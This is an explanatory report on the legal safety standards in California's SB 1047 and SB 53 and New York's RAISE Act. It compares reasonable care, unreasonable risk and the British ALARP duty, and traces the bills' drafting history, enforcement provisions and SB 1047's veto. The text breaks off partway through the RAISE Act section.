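# Reasonable care and unreasonable risk standards in US state frontier AI bills

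## What are these bills, and what do their legal standards mean?

In 2024 and 2025 the legislatures of California and New York passed three bills about frontier AI models, the largest and most capable general-purpose systems. Only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a handful of other companies have the money to build them. All three bills addressed the risk that such a model might help someone kill a great many people, for instance by guiding the design of a biological weapon, or might do damage on that scale while acting with little human supervision. The bills differed in the duties to the public that they placed on developers before any such harm occurs.

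The bills differ in what they require of a company before it releases a model that, according to its own tests, could substantially help someone plan a mass-casualty attack. California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required the company to take reasonable care, meaning to act as a reasonable developer would in its place. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), in the form that passed in June 2025, would have forbidden the release if it created an unreasonable risk of such harm. California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing such risks and to follow it.

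| Bill | Year and fate | Main duty | Developers within its reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | 2024; vetoed | Take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Those training a model with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and some who fine-tune such models |
| RAISE Act as passed (New York) | 2025; signed that December, then amended to remove the ban | Do not deploy a model if doing so creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Those that have trained a model on that scale and spent more than $100 million on computing for such models in total |
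| SB 53 (California) | 2025; in force | Publish a frontier AI framework and keep to it | Those training a model with more than 10^26 operations; the framework duty applies only above $500 million in annual revenue, affiliates included |

The disaster these bills address is called "critical harm" in the first two and "catastrophic risk" in SB 53, and each bill defines its term a little differently. New York's ban never took effect. The governor and the legislature agreed to replace it with duties close to California's through a chapter amendment, which is a bill that changes a newly signed law on terms the two have negotiated. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, has thus become the model for the surviving legislation. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number of companies SB 53 covers at about five to eight.

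"Reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk" both come from American accident law, and courts have spent a long time working out what they mean. British safety law has a different duty, to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). None of the three bills used ALARP, but it is a useful comparison because it is a general safety duty that a regulator has applied for decades to industries where one accident can kill many people.

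### Negligence and reasonable care

Negligence is a branch of tort law, the mostly judge-made rules under which someone who has suffered harm can sue whoever caused it. A plaintiff must prove four things: the defendant owed her a duty of care, the defendant breached that duty, the breach caused her loss, and the loss is of a kind the law compensates.

The duty of reasonable care is seldom in doubt when the danger is physical. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that American tort law by default requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. A company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, even people it has no contract with. Frontier developers therefore already have this duty, even without new legislation.

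Courts use the reasonable care standard to decide whether a developer breached its duty. The test is objective, so a developer that sincerely believed its testing was good enough has still breached the duty if a reasonable developer in the same situation would have tested more. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts look to earlier cases and expert opinion, and treat a failure to follow the industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. But a developer can follow common industry practice and still be in breach. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) describe a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, yet the court found a breach because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost without it. By the same reasoning, an AI company that tests its models exactly as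 its competitors do could breach its duty if the whole industry tests too little.

Causation is harder to prove. In an example from van der Merwe and colleagues, a company releases a system without checking carefully how people might misuse it, and within months a criminal uses it to develop a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. The victims would need to show that the criminal could not have developed the worm without the system, or with a version that had decent safeguards. They would also have to answer the argument that the criminal's act was an "intervening cause", which usually frees the company from liability if it could not have foreseen that sort of misuse. The companies' public warnings about misuse weaken this argument.

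A negligence claim requires damage, so a company that carelessly releases a dangerous model owes nothing in negligence if nobody gets hurt. This is one reason a legislature might write "reasonable care" into a statute even though the common law already imposes it. The statute can keep the same standard of conduct and let a public official enforce it before harm happens.

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused whether or not it took care. Courts reserve this standard for a short list of cases, including abnormally dangerous activities such as storing explosives in populated areas. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably be added to the list, but they say courts are slow to expand it.

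The best-known answer to how much care is reasonable came from Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (Hand, 1947). He had to apportion the loss of a barge, the *Anna C*, which sank in New York Harbor on January 4, 1944. Two men from a tug had adjusted the ropes that held it and five other barges to a pier, then removed a line that ran to the next tier of barges. The ropes gave way, the barges drifted, and a tanker's propeller broke a hole near the bottom of the *Anna C*. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the bargee, the man in charge of the barge, had gone ashore the evening before. Nobody noticed the leak, and the barge dumped its cargo of flour and sank.

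The tug's side was plainly at fault for the ropes. What remained open was whether the barge's owner should bear part of the loss because its own man was away. Hand went through a century of decisions on absent bargees and found no general rule in them. There could not be one, he thought, because the owner's duty depends on three things that vary with the time and the place: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L, for loss), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who leaves out a precaution is liable if

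B < P × L

A storm raises the probability that a barge will break loose (P), as does a crowded harbour where tugs constantly move barges. But the bargee has to go ashore at times, since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". Hand held only that, given the short January days and the wartime traffic, it was fair to require a man aboard during the working hours of daylight. The bargee had been away for twenty-one hours and had made up a story to explain his absence. The owner therefore had to bear part of the loss from the sinking, but none of the loss from the collision.

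Hand put no numbers to any of the letters, and juries today ordinarily hear an instruction about a reasonably careful person, without algebra. The formula is better read as a list of factors and whether each one weighs for or against taking a precaution. A precaution usually reduces a risk without eliminating it, so its burden should be compared with the part of P × L that it would remove, a refinement the barge case did not need. If a filter on a model's answers would stop half of the dangerous uses, its burden should be compared with half of the expected harm. Each precaution is also assessed separately, whether it is a further month of testing, tighter security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or a delay in release. For a mass-casualty event, P is small and poorly known while L is enormous, so a modest change in the estimate of P can reverse the result.

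### Unreasonable risk

The classic definition of "unreasonable risk" is in the Restatements of Torts, which are summaries of American case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars. Courts rely on them heavily but are not bound by them. The Restatement (Second), of 1965, defines negligence as conduct that falls below the legal standard for protecting others against unreasonable risk of harm. It treats a risk as unreasonable when its magnitude outweighs the utility of the act, or of the particular manner in which the person does it. Magnitude depends on the chance of harm, its severity and the number of people in danger. Utility depends on the social value of the act's purpose, how likely the act is to achieve it, and whether a less dangerous way would work as well.

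The words about "manner" mean that a risk can be unreasonable in two ways. The activity as a whole may not be worth its dangers, however well someone carries it out. Or the activity may be worthwhile, but someone failed to use an easy safeguard. Hand's formula fits the second case well. It fits the first less obviously, because the only precaution left is to give up the activity, and B becomes everything the public and the company would lose by doing so.

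The Restatement (Third), whose volume on physical harm appeared in 2010, centres on reasonable care. The primary factors it names are Hand's three variables, which are the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity and the burden of precautions. For American lawyers, then, "reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk" express the same idea, because somebody who fails to take reasonable care creates an unreasonable risk, and vice versa.

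A legislature's choice between "reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk" can change what a court examines. Under a duty to take reasonable care, the court compares what the developer did with what it should have done. If the bill instead bans deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk, the court asks how dangerous the release was.

A duty of reasonable care and a ban on unreasonable risk can lead to different results. Suppose a company tests its model thoroughly, using the best known methods, finds nothing alarming and releases it, but the model has a dangerous ability that no test available at the time could have revealed. The company took reasonable care. It broke the ban if "unreasonable risk" means the actual risk, but not if it means the risk as a sensible developer would have seen it. Now suppose another company hardly tests its model, which happens to be harmless. That company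 breached a duty of care when it released the model (although nobody could sue it in negligence, because there was no damage), but it did not break the ban.

The Restatement's definition tends to support the reading that is more lenient towards careful companies, since it refers to risks that a reasonable person would recognise. A court that applied this definition to a statute would considerably narrow the gap between a ban on deployment and a duty of reasonable care. The two would still differ for a company that has taken every precaution it can think of and knows its model is still very dangerous. Strictly, reasonable care may require that company to withhold the model, but the company could at least argue that it met its duty by taking every precaution there was. That argument would not be a defence under a ban, because the ban depends on the risk that remains after precautions.

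### As low as reasonably practicable

The British duty comes from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Section 2 requires every employer to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, the health, safety and welfare at work of its employees. Section 3 requires the employer to run its undertaking so that, again so far as is reasonably practicable, it does not expose other people to risks to their health or safety. A chemical works owes the first duty to its staff and the second to people in the surrounding town. Breach is a crime even if no one is harmed, and Elliott and Appleby stress in the trade magazine *Safety and Health Practitioner* (SHP) that these sections are backed by criminal sanctions.

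The Act's phrase is "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers and risk specialists use the term ALARP, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act, treats the two as the same test.

The meaning of "reasonably practicable" is usually traced to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a miner who died in a fall on an underground roadway. According to CASCAIDr's note on the case (2017), the Coal Mines Act 1911 put the mine owner under an absolute duty to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure, and the owner could escape civil liability for a breach only by proving that it was not reasonably practicable to avoid it. Lord Justice Asquith described a pair of scales, with the risk on one side and the sacrifice that the safety measure would involve, in money, time or trouble, on the other. The owner succeeds only by showing gross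 disproportion between the two, meaning that the risk is trivial compared with the sacrifice.

The test therefore favors taking precautions. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for the regulator's own staff, says the presumption is that the employer will adopt the measure, and that a measure can be reasonably practicable even when it costs more than the benefit it brings. Under Hand's formula, by contrast, an owner may leave out a precaution that costs slightly more than the harm it would avert. The guide gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five people from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, and spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate.

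There is no figure for cases between the extremes. In its longer principles for inspectors, HSE uses a "proportion factor", the highest ratio of cost to benefit that an employer has to accept, and says it should rise with the size of the risk. HSE gives no way to calculate the factor and concedes that no authoritative case deals with the point. It relies on a remark by Lord Justice Tucker in the Edwards case that cost weighs less as the risk gets greater. It also says the judgement should reflect the chance of many people dying at once, because society minds one accident that kills ten people more than ten accidents that kill one each.

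Most ALARP decisions involve no calculation. An inspector compares what the employer does with recognised good practice, meaning standards that the regulator has accepted as satisfying the law. Neither common industry practice nor the stricter practice of a few leading firms necessarily qualifies. Where a technology is too new to have established good practice, HSE tells its staff to apply whatever existing practice fits and then work from first principles. They ask what more the employer could do and presume that the employer will do it, unless the burden would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. A formal cost-benefit analysis may help here, but its result is one consideration among several.

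The duty does not depend on an employer's ability to pay, so a struggling firm must install any safeguard that a rich one would have to install. It also bears much more on how a business runs than on whether it may run. Where a dangerous design is essential to a business, HSE accepts that it could not stop the business by rejecting the design, and would instead ask how far the design's risks can be reduced. It expects such cases to be rare. ALARP leaves some risk in place, and HSE acknowledges in its guidance that some accidents will follow. At least on paper, a ban on unreasonable risk bears more on whether a release may go ahead, since its only effect is to stop one.

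In an American negligence case, the claimant must prove the breach. Section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 reverses this for the "reasonably practicable" duties, so in a prosecution the accused must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. According to a summary of *R v Chargot Ltd* (2008) by LCCSA, an association of London criminal solicitors, the prosecution must first show that the employer did not achieve the result that section 2 or 3 describes, but need not identify and prove specific breaches of duty. The employer must then prove its defence. In the same case, Lord Hope said that the Act was aimed at material risks that any reasonable person would appreciate and guard against, not at trivial or fanciful ones.

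Putting the burden on a criminal defendant is unusual, and it drew objections early. In 1975 a member of Parliament asked the government to move it back to the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused because defendants "will already have considered as part of their statutory duty" what means of protection were practicable, according to Hansard. An employer who has done the thinking the Act requires should already know the answer. Lower courts later disagreed about section 40, until a Court of Appeal decision in December 2002 left the burden with the accused and appeared to settle the conflict, according to *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden of proof*, a briefing by the law firm CMS.

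HSE's guidance may overstate how far ALARP exceeds reasonable care. In *Baker v Quantum* (2011), a case about hearing loss from factory noise, the UK Supreme Court considered an older factory statute with the same "reasonably practicable" qualification. Lord Mance, who gave the lead judgment, rejected the idea that safety is a fixed quantity and held that courts must judge it by the knowledge and standards of the time. He also cited a 1957 judge who first suggested that the statutory duty was stricter than the common-law one, but concluded that treating the two as roughly equal was "not very far wrong". SHP reports that Lord Mance also criticised the gross disproportion test, which HSE's staff guidance still applies. If the two standards are roughly equal, most of the remaining difference is the burden of proof, which matters when the company running a dangerous process holds the facts about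 it.

### Duties to disclose

Under reasonable care, unreasonable risk and ALARP standards, a court or regulator can decide that a developer was not safe enough. It weighs the danger against the burden of reducing it, and its judgment overrides the developer's. A disclosure duty requires a developer to state what it does about a risk, and perhaps to do what it stated. An official can check compliance without weighing the risk, by comparing the document with the statute and then the developer's conduct with the document.

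SB 53 belongs here, although descriptions of it are sometimes unclear about this. Brookings writes that the law's standard for catastrophic risk gives courts and regulators a "duty of care" to apply, but later in the same article describes California's approach as governance by transparency, without direct constraint on what models can do. The second description is accurate, because a duty of care requires a standard set outside the company, and under SB 53 the standard is largely the one the company wrote for itself.

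## How did SB 1047 arrive at "reasonable care", and what would it have required?

SB 1047 would also have required each developer to write a safety plan, called a safety and security protocol, but the state would have held that plan to a standard the developer did not choose. Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. The wording of its safety standard for models changed several times before the legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and some of the best-known objections were to wording that had been removed by then.

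The disasters the bill addressed stayed much the same. In the enrolled bill, which both houses passed, "critical harm" covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model that acted with limited human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity also counted. The model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it, and the definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

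### "Reasonably exclude" and "reasonable assurance"

| Version (2024) | Standard | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| April 16 | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | An optional exemption, and the tests in the protocol |
| June 5 | "Reasonable assurance" that the model has no hazardous capability | The same two places |
| June 18 committee amendments | Reasonable assurance that the model poses no unreasonable risk of critical harm | The protocol of every covered developer |
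| Enrolled, late August | "Reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | The protocol, and the developer's other safeguards |

Under the April 16 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by claiming a "limited duty exemption". To qualify, it had to reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability, meaning an ability that someone could use to cause one of these disasters. It also had to exclude the possibility that the model came close to having one, after allowing for a margin of safety and for changes others might make after training. Before training, the developer could reach this conclusion by predicting that the model would score lower on the relevant benchmarks than one that plainly lacked such abilities. An honest mistake was not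 a breach if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the bill's other duties.

Opponents thought hardly any model would qualify for the exemption. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* pointed out that a capability counted as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to bring it out. Because modification can add almost any capability to a model, the Alliance, a coalition that favors open AI development, called the requirement "nearly impossible to meet". The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* went further, claiming that the exemption would require developers to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. That was wrong, because the exemption was optional and a developer without it could still train its model if it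 met the duties on security, shutdown and testing. But the coalition's worry had some basis, since the protocol of a developer without the exemption also had to specify test results that would "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability.

On June 5 the California Legislature replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "reasonable assurance", a phrase the April version had already used for the protocol as a whole. Financial auditors use the phrase to mean a high but not absolute level of confidence. The bill's only definition was that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The new wording was easier to meet, since a developer can be confident that a model lacks an ability without being able to exclude the possibility that the model has it.

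Two weeks later the exemption was removed entirely. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained of a "catch-22" in which a developer could not know whether its model was exempt until it had trained it, and could not train it until it knew. The second claim was mistaken, because developers could lawfully train a model without the exemption. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on June 18, nevertheless accepted that the exemption put developers in an impossible position. It added that a bill based on the premise that very large models are inherently risky had little reason to exempt some of them.

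The same amendments shifted the bill's language from hazardous capabilities to risk. Every covered developer's protocol now had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A model could contain detailed information about pathogens and still meet this standard if the safeguards around it kept the risk low enough. The committee described these requirements as "not onerous" because they applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train and broadly matched what developers already claimed to do.

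Critics continued to say that the bill demanded proof. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, which Brookings published in September 2024, collected claims that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model would end in catastrophe. Researchers at Caltech who opposed the bill had called that degree of confidence "virtually impossible". Brookings agreed that it would be difficult to reach, because it is hard to find out everything a large language model can do and the methods for doing so are still developing. But Brookings was right that the claims misrepresented the bill's text, which required reasonable assurance and expressly disclaimed certainty when the Caltech letter came out.

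The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made a better objection in an August 2 letter to Wiener. The definition did not require developers to be certain, but it also did not specify how confident they had to be. A developer that was 90 percent confident its model posed no unreasonable risk could not have told from the bill whether that was enough.

The firm's other legal argument was weaker. It said the bill created new civil liability, because contracts between developers and users generally bar negligence claims for purely economic loss. But the victims of a bioweapon would suffer more than economic loss, and most would never have signed a contract with the developer. The firm's point about remedies was stronger, since negligence law has no equivalent to a state fine for a violation that harmed nobody.

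Reasonable assurance and reasonable care would have led to different decisions in at least one common situation. Suppose a company has run every test it knows for whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon, and the results are ambiguous. The company has tested carefully but still has no assurance about the model. Under the June wording, which required reasonable assurance, it should keep testing, add safeguards until the doubt no longer matters, or hold the model back. Under a duty of reasonable care, it may go ahead if a reasonable developer with the same results would.

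Brookings concluded that the later change to reasonable care probably meant "less rigor in safety and more certainty in the legal environment". That seems right about safety, but the gain in legal certainty is limited. Courts have long applied reasonable care, but no precedent settles how long a company should test a model for knowledge of weapons.

### Anthropic's letters and the August amendments

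On July 23 Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it did not support the bill as it stood but would if the legislature made a long list of changes. Its main complaint was that the state could sue a company for large penalties before any harm had occurred if the company's tests did not give "reasonable assurance", even though best practices in the field were still a matter of original research. As evidence, it said its leaders had spent months drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework much like the bill's protocol, and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch.

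Anthropic wanted to replace most enforcement before harm with what it called deterrence. Each developer would have to publish and implement a protocol, but would decide what to put in it. Before any harm occurred, the state would act on little besides imminent catastrophic risks and dishonesty about the protocol. If a protocol that fell short of best practice materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if a criminal had used the model to cause it. Anthropic therefore proposed making the quality of the protocol a factor in whether the developer had exercised "reasonable care".

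In its letter, Anthropic defended this liability by comparing AI developers with laptop manufacturers. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts rightly don't hold the manufacturer liable, because it had no realistic way to prevent the misuse. An AI developer can train its system to refuse, so Anthropic argued that the developer has a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. Anthropic also listed as an advantage of deterrence that companies that doubt catastrophic risks could choose not to guard against them, at their own peril. This is also a drawback, because if such a company were wrong, the public would be in peril too and would learn of the mistake only when the company did.

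Wiener announced his amendments on August 15. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), he said they took Anthropic's concerns into account. They changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" throughout and dropped plans for the Frontier Model Division, a state agency to oversee developers. They also removed the penalty of perjury for false certifications and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat.

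Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explained the new standard in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He wrote that models can behave in unexpected ways and nobody can foresee every harm, so the bill should concentrate on testing and reducing risk. He also noted that reasonable care is the most common standard in existing tort liability. Earlier versions of the bill had required developers to specify their tests before training began, which Anthropic had called impractical for training runs that last months. The amendments would instead have developers record the specific tests before release.

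Anthropic had proposed that a court consider reasonable care after a catastrophe, but the amended bill made it a duty that began before training. In a second letter, to Governor Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) described the bill as about halfway between the original and its own proposal. It thought the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs but was not certain. It liked that the bill tied a developer's liability to the quality of its protocol. It still worried about enforcement before harm occurred, partly because outside auditors would have to assess whether a developer had taken reasonable care, and partly because the Attorney General could still seek an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) at that stage.

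The amendments did not satisfy the bill's firmer opponents. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) told the Speaker of the California Assembly on August 19 that the bill had gained flexibility and clarity, but that its underlying construct still had substantial problems. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from a trade association of internet companies and its allies, objected that developers would have to provide reasonable care "that their models won't create harm", and quoted eight members of Congress on how hard it is to certify outcomes. This misreads reasonable care as a guarantee, when a developer that takes reasonable care has not breached the duty even if its model does harm. The signatories also thought the law should regulate the misuse of models rather than their development, an objection that does not depend on the standard's wording.

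Anthropic's view of SB 1047 had hardened by the time it endorsed SB 53 a year later, when it said "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued the earlier bill. That description fits the spring versions, which required developers to implement all relevant official guidance and industry best practice, but it fits the August version poorly. Anthropic itself had told Newsom that the August version left the details of a protocol to the company.

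### What the enrolled bill required

Most of the duties are in section 22603 of the enrolled bill, arranged by stage. Under subdivision (a), before training started, the developer would have needed reasonable cybersecurity, including against sophisticated attackers, and the ability to shut the model down promptly. It would also have had to write the safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy, and make sure its staff followed the protocol as written.

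Paragraph (a)(3) required the protocol to specify protections and procedures that, if successfully carried out, would meet the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protocol had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed them. It also had to describe a testing procedure that covered the dangers from later modification of the model, and state the conditions under which the developer would shut the model down. The paragraph did not require any particular test or safeguard.

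Paragraph (a)(8) then required the developer to take reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" against unreasonable risks, so its duty went beyond following its protocol. For example, a developer that fully followed its protocol would still have breached (a)(8) if it failed to restrict which employees could copy the model's weights and a reasonable developer would have done so.

Subdivision (b) applied before release, and also before any internal use beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. A company that wanted its new model to write the company's own software would have had to complete four steps first:

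- Under (b)(1), assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm.
- Under (b)(2), record the tests and their results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing, and keep the record for as long as the model was available plus five years.
- Under (b)(3), take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards against critical harm.
- Under (b)(4), take reasonable care to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace the model's actions, and any critical harm that resulted, back to the model.

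From January 1, 2026, subdivision (e) would have required an annual independent audit. The auditor would have assessed the developer's compliance with the whole section, listed any failures and examined the company's internal controls. The developer would have published a redacted version of the report and given the Attorney General the full one on request. The developer would not have had to follow the auditor's recommendations. But a published finding that a company had not taken reasonable care would have been hard to explain in court after an accident, which is probably why Anthropic counted the audit as a form of enforcement before harm.

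Subdivision (i) would have required developers to consider industry best practices and applicable guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, California's Government Operations Agency and other reputable standard-setting bodies. A developer could have considered guidance and chosen not to follow it, though it would presumably have wanted to record a good reason. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours and file a yearly statement of compliance signed by a senior officer. That statement would have had to assess the risk that the protocol would be inadequate even if the developer followed it.

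### Could a careful developer have broken the ban?

Subdivision (c) would have separately prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model, or using it beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The subdivision does not use the words "reasonable care". SB 1047 contained both of the standards in this report's title, although it is generally known as the reasonable care bill.

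The drafting history suggests that the legislature meant the ban to be more than a duty to try. The June 5 version told developers to "refrain" from releasing a model if an unreasonable risk remained. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection looked up "refrain" in a dictionary and worried that it arguably required a developer only to do its best not to release the model. The committee substituted "shall not" to make the prohibition clear. The August amendments wrote reasonable care into several of the duties in subdivisions (a) and (b), such as (a)(8) and (b)(3), but not into (c). Courts usually assume that a difference like this is deliberate.

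Other evidence favors a softer reading of the ban. An unreasonable risk is traditionally one that a reasonable person would recognise as too great, and the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an explanation of the amended bill, explains the term as a risk that "a reasonable person would not find reasonable". Calvin said the bill changed to reasonable care because nobody can foresee every harm. It would be odd to relax the other duties for that reason but ignore it in the ban. The ban had also narrowed since June, when it covered an unreasonable risk that a model "can" cause or enable a critical harm; the enrolled text replaced "can" with "will".

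A developer whose model had a dangerous ability that no available test could reveal would therefore probably have been safe. The harder case is a company that wants to publish the weights of a model that its own tests show to be a real help in designing a pathogen. The company has trained the model to refuse such requests and has no better safeguard. Brookings noted in 2024 that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The company might argue that it took all the care it could under (b)(3), but that would not help it under (c), because the ban also covered modified copies of the model, and the risk from those copies would remain however careful the company had been.

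So a careful developer could have violated the ban, though mainly by releasing a model that it knew or should have known was still too dangerous. No court had to choose between the readings.

### The four factors

Section 22606(b) listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had exercised reasonable care, and called them "relevant but not conclusive":

- the quality of the developer's protocol;
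- how faithfully the developer implemented and followed it;
- whether the protocol, in quality and implementation, was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models;
- the quality and rigor with which the developer investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm.

The June 5 version of the bill, which predated Anthropic's July letter, already had five similar factors. They were meant for model jury instructions, which the Frontier Model Division would have drafted and the state's Judicial Council could have adopted or ignored. The August amendments removed the Division from the bill and put a shorter list of factors into the statute, which would have required courts to treat them as relevant.

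The comparison with other developers looks like the weak point. If every leading company cut its testing for biological risks from three months to two weeks, their protocols would still be "comparable" to one another, so none would look worse on this factor, even though the public would be less safe. Few developers have comparably powerful models, so one or two companies can shift the benchmark. A company well ahead of its rivals might have nobody to compare itself with.

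The rest of the section reduces this problem. A court could have found two weeks of testing poor under the factors on quality and rigor, neither of which depends on what competitors do. No factor was conclusive, so a company could not have won just by showing that it was average. A judge could have reasoned, as the court did in 1932 about the tugboat without a radio, that common practice was no excuse. Developers would also have had to consider official guidance, which would not automatically weaken when industry practice did.

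The comparison could also push standards up. If one company adopted a much better protocol, its rivals' protocols would become inferior, and the Attorney General could compare them because every developer would have had to publish its protocol. The factor therefore rewards keeping pace with the industry, whether the industry's standards are rising or falling. If the whole industry were lax, a developer could have used that as some evidence in its defense, but it would not have been immune from liability.

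The factor on following the protocol has a similar problem. By itself, it favors a company that promises little and does it over one that promises a lot and falls slightly short. A court would have had to correct for that by also looking at the quality of the promises.

### Enforcement

Only the Attorney General could have sued a developer for breach of these safety duties. Employees who suffered retaliation for reporting problems could have asked a court for an injunction, but victims of an accident would have had to rely on ordinary negligence law, which the bill left in place. The bill would also have voided any contract term in which a developer tried to shift its liability under the bill to its users.

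The civil penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for later violations, based on average market prices for cloud computing. The developer of a model that just met the $100 million threshold would have faced a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million after that. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, including punitive damages, which matters because $10 million is small beside the $500 million of damage that could qualify as a critical harm.

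These penalties would have applied only to violations on or after January 1, 2026 that caused death, bodily harm, or harm to or theft of property, or that amounted to an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The harm did not have to be a critical harm, so one injured person could have been enough. But if a company had skipped its tests and released a model that turned out to be harmless, the state could not have fined it for skipping them.

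The August amendments stopped the state from seeking civil penalties before a harm had occurred or was imminent, but made it somewhat easier to seek an injunction that early. Under the June 5 version, a court could grant an injunction only in response to harm or an imminent threat, while civil penalties carried no such condition. The enrolled bill applied the condition to civil penalties and not to injunctions, which is why Anthropic was still complaining about injunctions on August 21. Brookings was therefore not quite right that the Attorney General could sue only once a critical harm was imminent or had occurred, though its view that the amendments significantly weakened the bill is fair.

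Those orders would still have been hard to get. Calvin pointed out that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, a standard he called high but reachable. The ban in (c) would have depended heavily on injunctions. A one-in-a-thousand annual risk of mass casualties can be unreasonable even when no harm is imminent, and in such a case the Attorney General could have asked a court to stop the release but could not have fined the company for it.

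### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected mostly to which models the bill covered. He argued that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wrote that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" as long as a large system performed them.

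He was right about the coverage. The Government Operations Agency could have changed the computing threshold starting in 2027, but not the $100 million cost threshold, so a cheap model specialised for work on pathogens would have stayed outside the bill however dangerous it was. A covered model would have needed the same protocol whether its customers used it for chemistry or for summarising emails. Wiener's side could answer that a general-purpose model can be used in many settings, and that if it can help with a weapon, its developer has to deal with that ability wherever customers use it.

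In his veto, Newsom objected to the range of systems and uses that the bill's "stringent standards" covered. Those standards presumably included the duty of care, but he could have made the same objection if the bill had still required reasonable assurance. He also agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. The long argument over how much care to require had produced a standard that Anthropic could cautiously accept, but Newsom's objection did not depend on that standard.

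## What did New York's ban on "unreasonable risk" require, and why was it removed?

California's SB 1047 combined a duty of reasonable care with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. New York's RAISE Act kept the ban but dropped the words "reasonable care". Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the bill on March 5, 2025, five months after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it in the Senate. In *The RAISE Act*, MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, described the bill as inspired by SB 1047.

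### The text that passed

Both houses passed the bill on June 12, 2025. Much of the final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), concerns documents. It required a large developer to write and publish a safety and security protocol, keep records of its tests, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Two short provisions of section 1421 set the safety standard. Paragraph 1(e) required the developer to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" before deploying a frontier model. Subdivision 2 prohibited the developer from deploying the model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm".

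Suppose a company finds that its new model gives real help with growing a dangerous virus, and it adds a filter that blocks most such requests. Paragraph 1(e) requires the filter to be an appropriate response. Under subdivision 2, the company must still hold the model back if the danger that gets past the filter is too great, even if no better filter exists. As in SB 1047, the ban also covered most internal use of the model.

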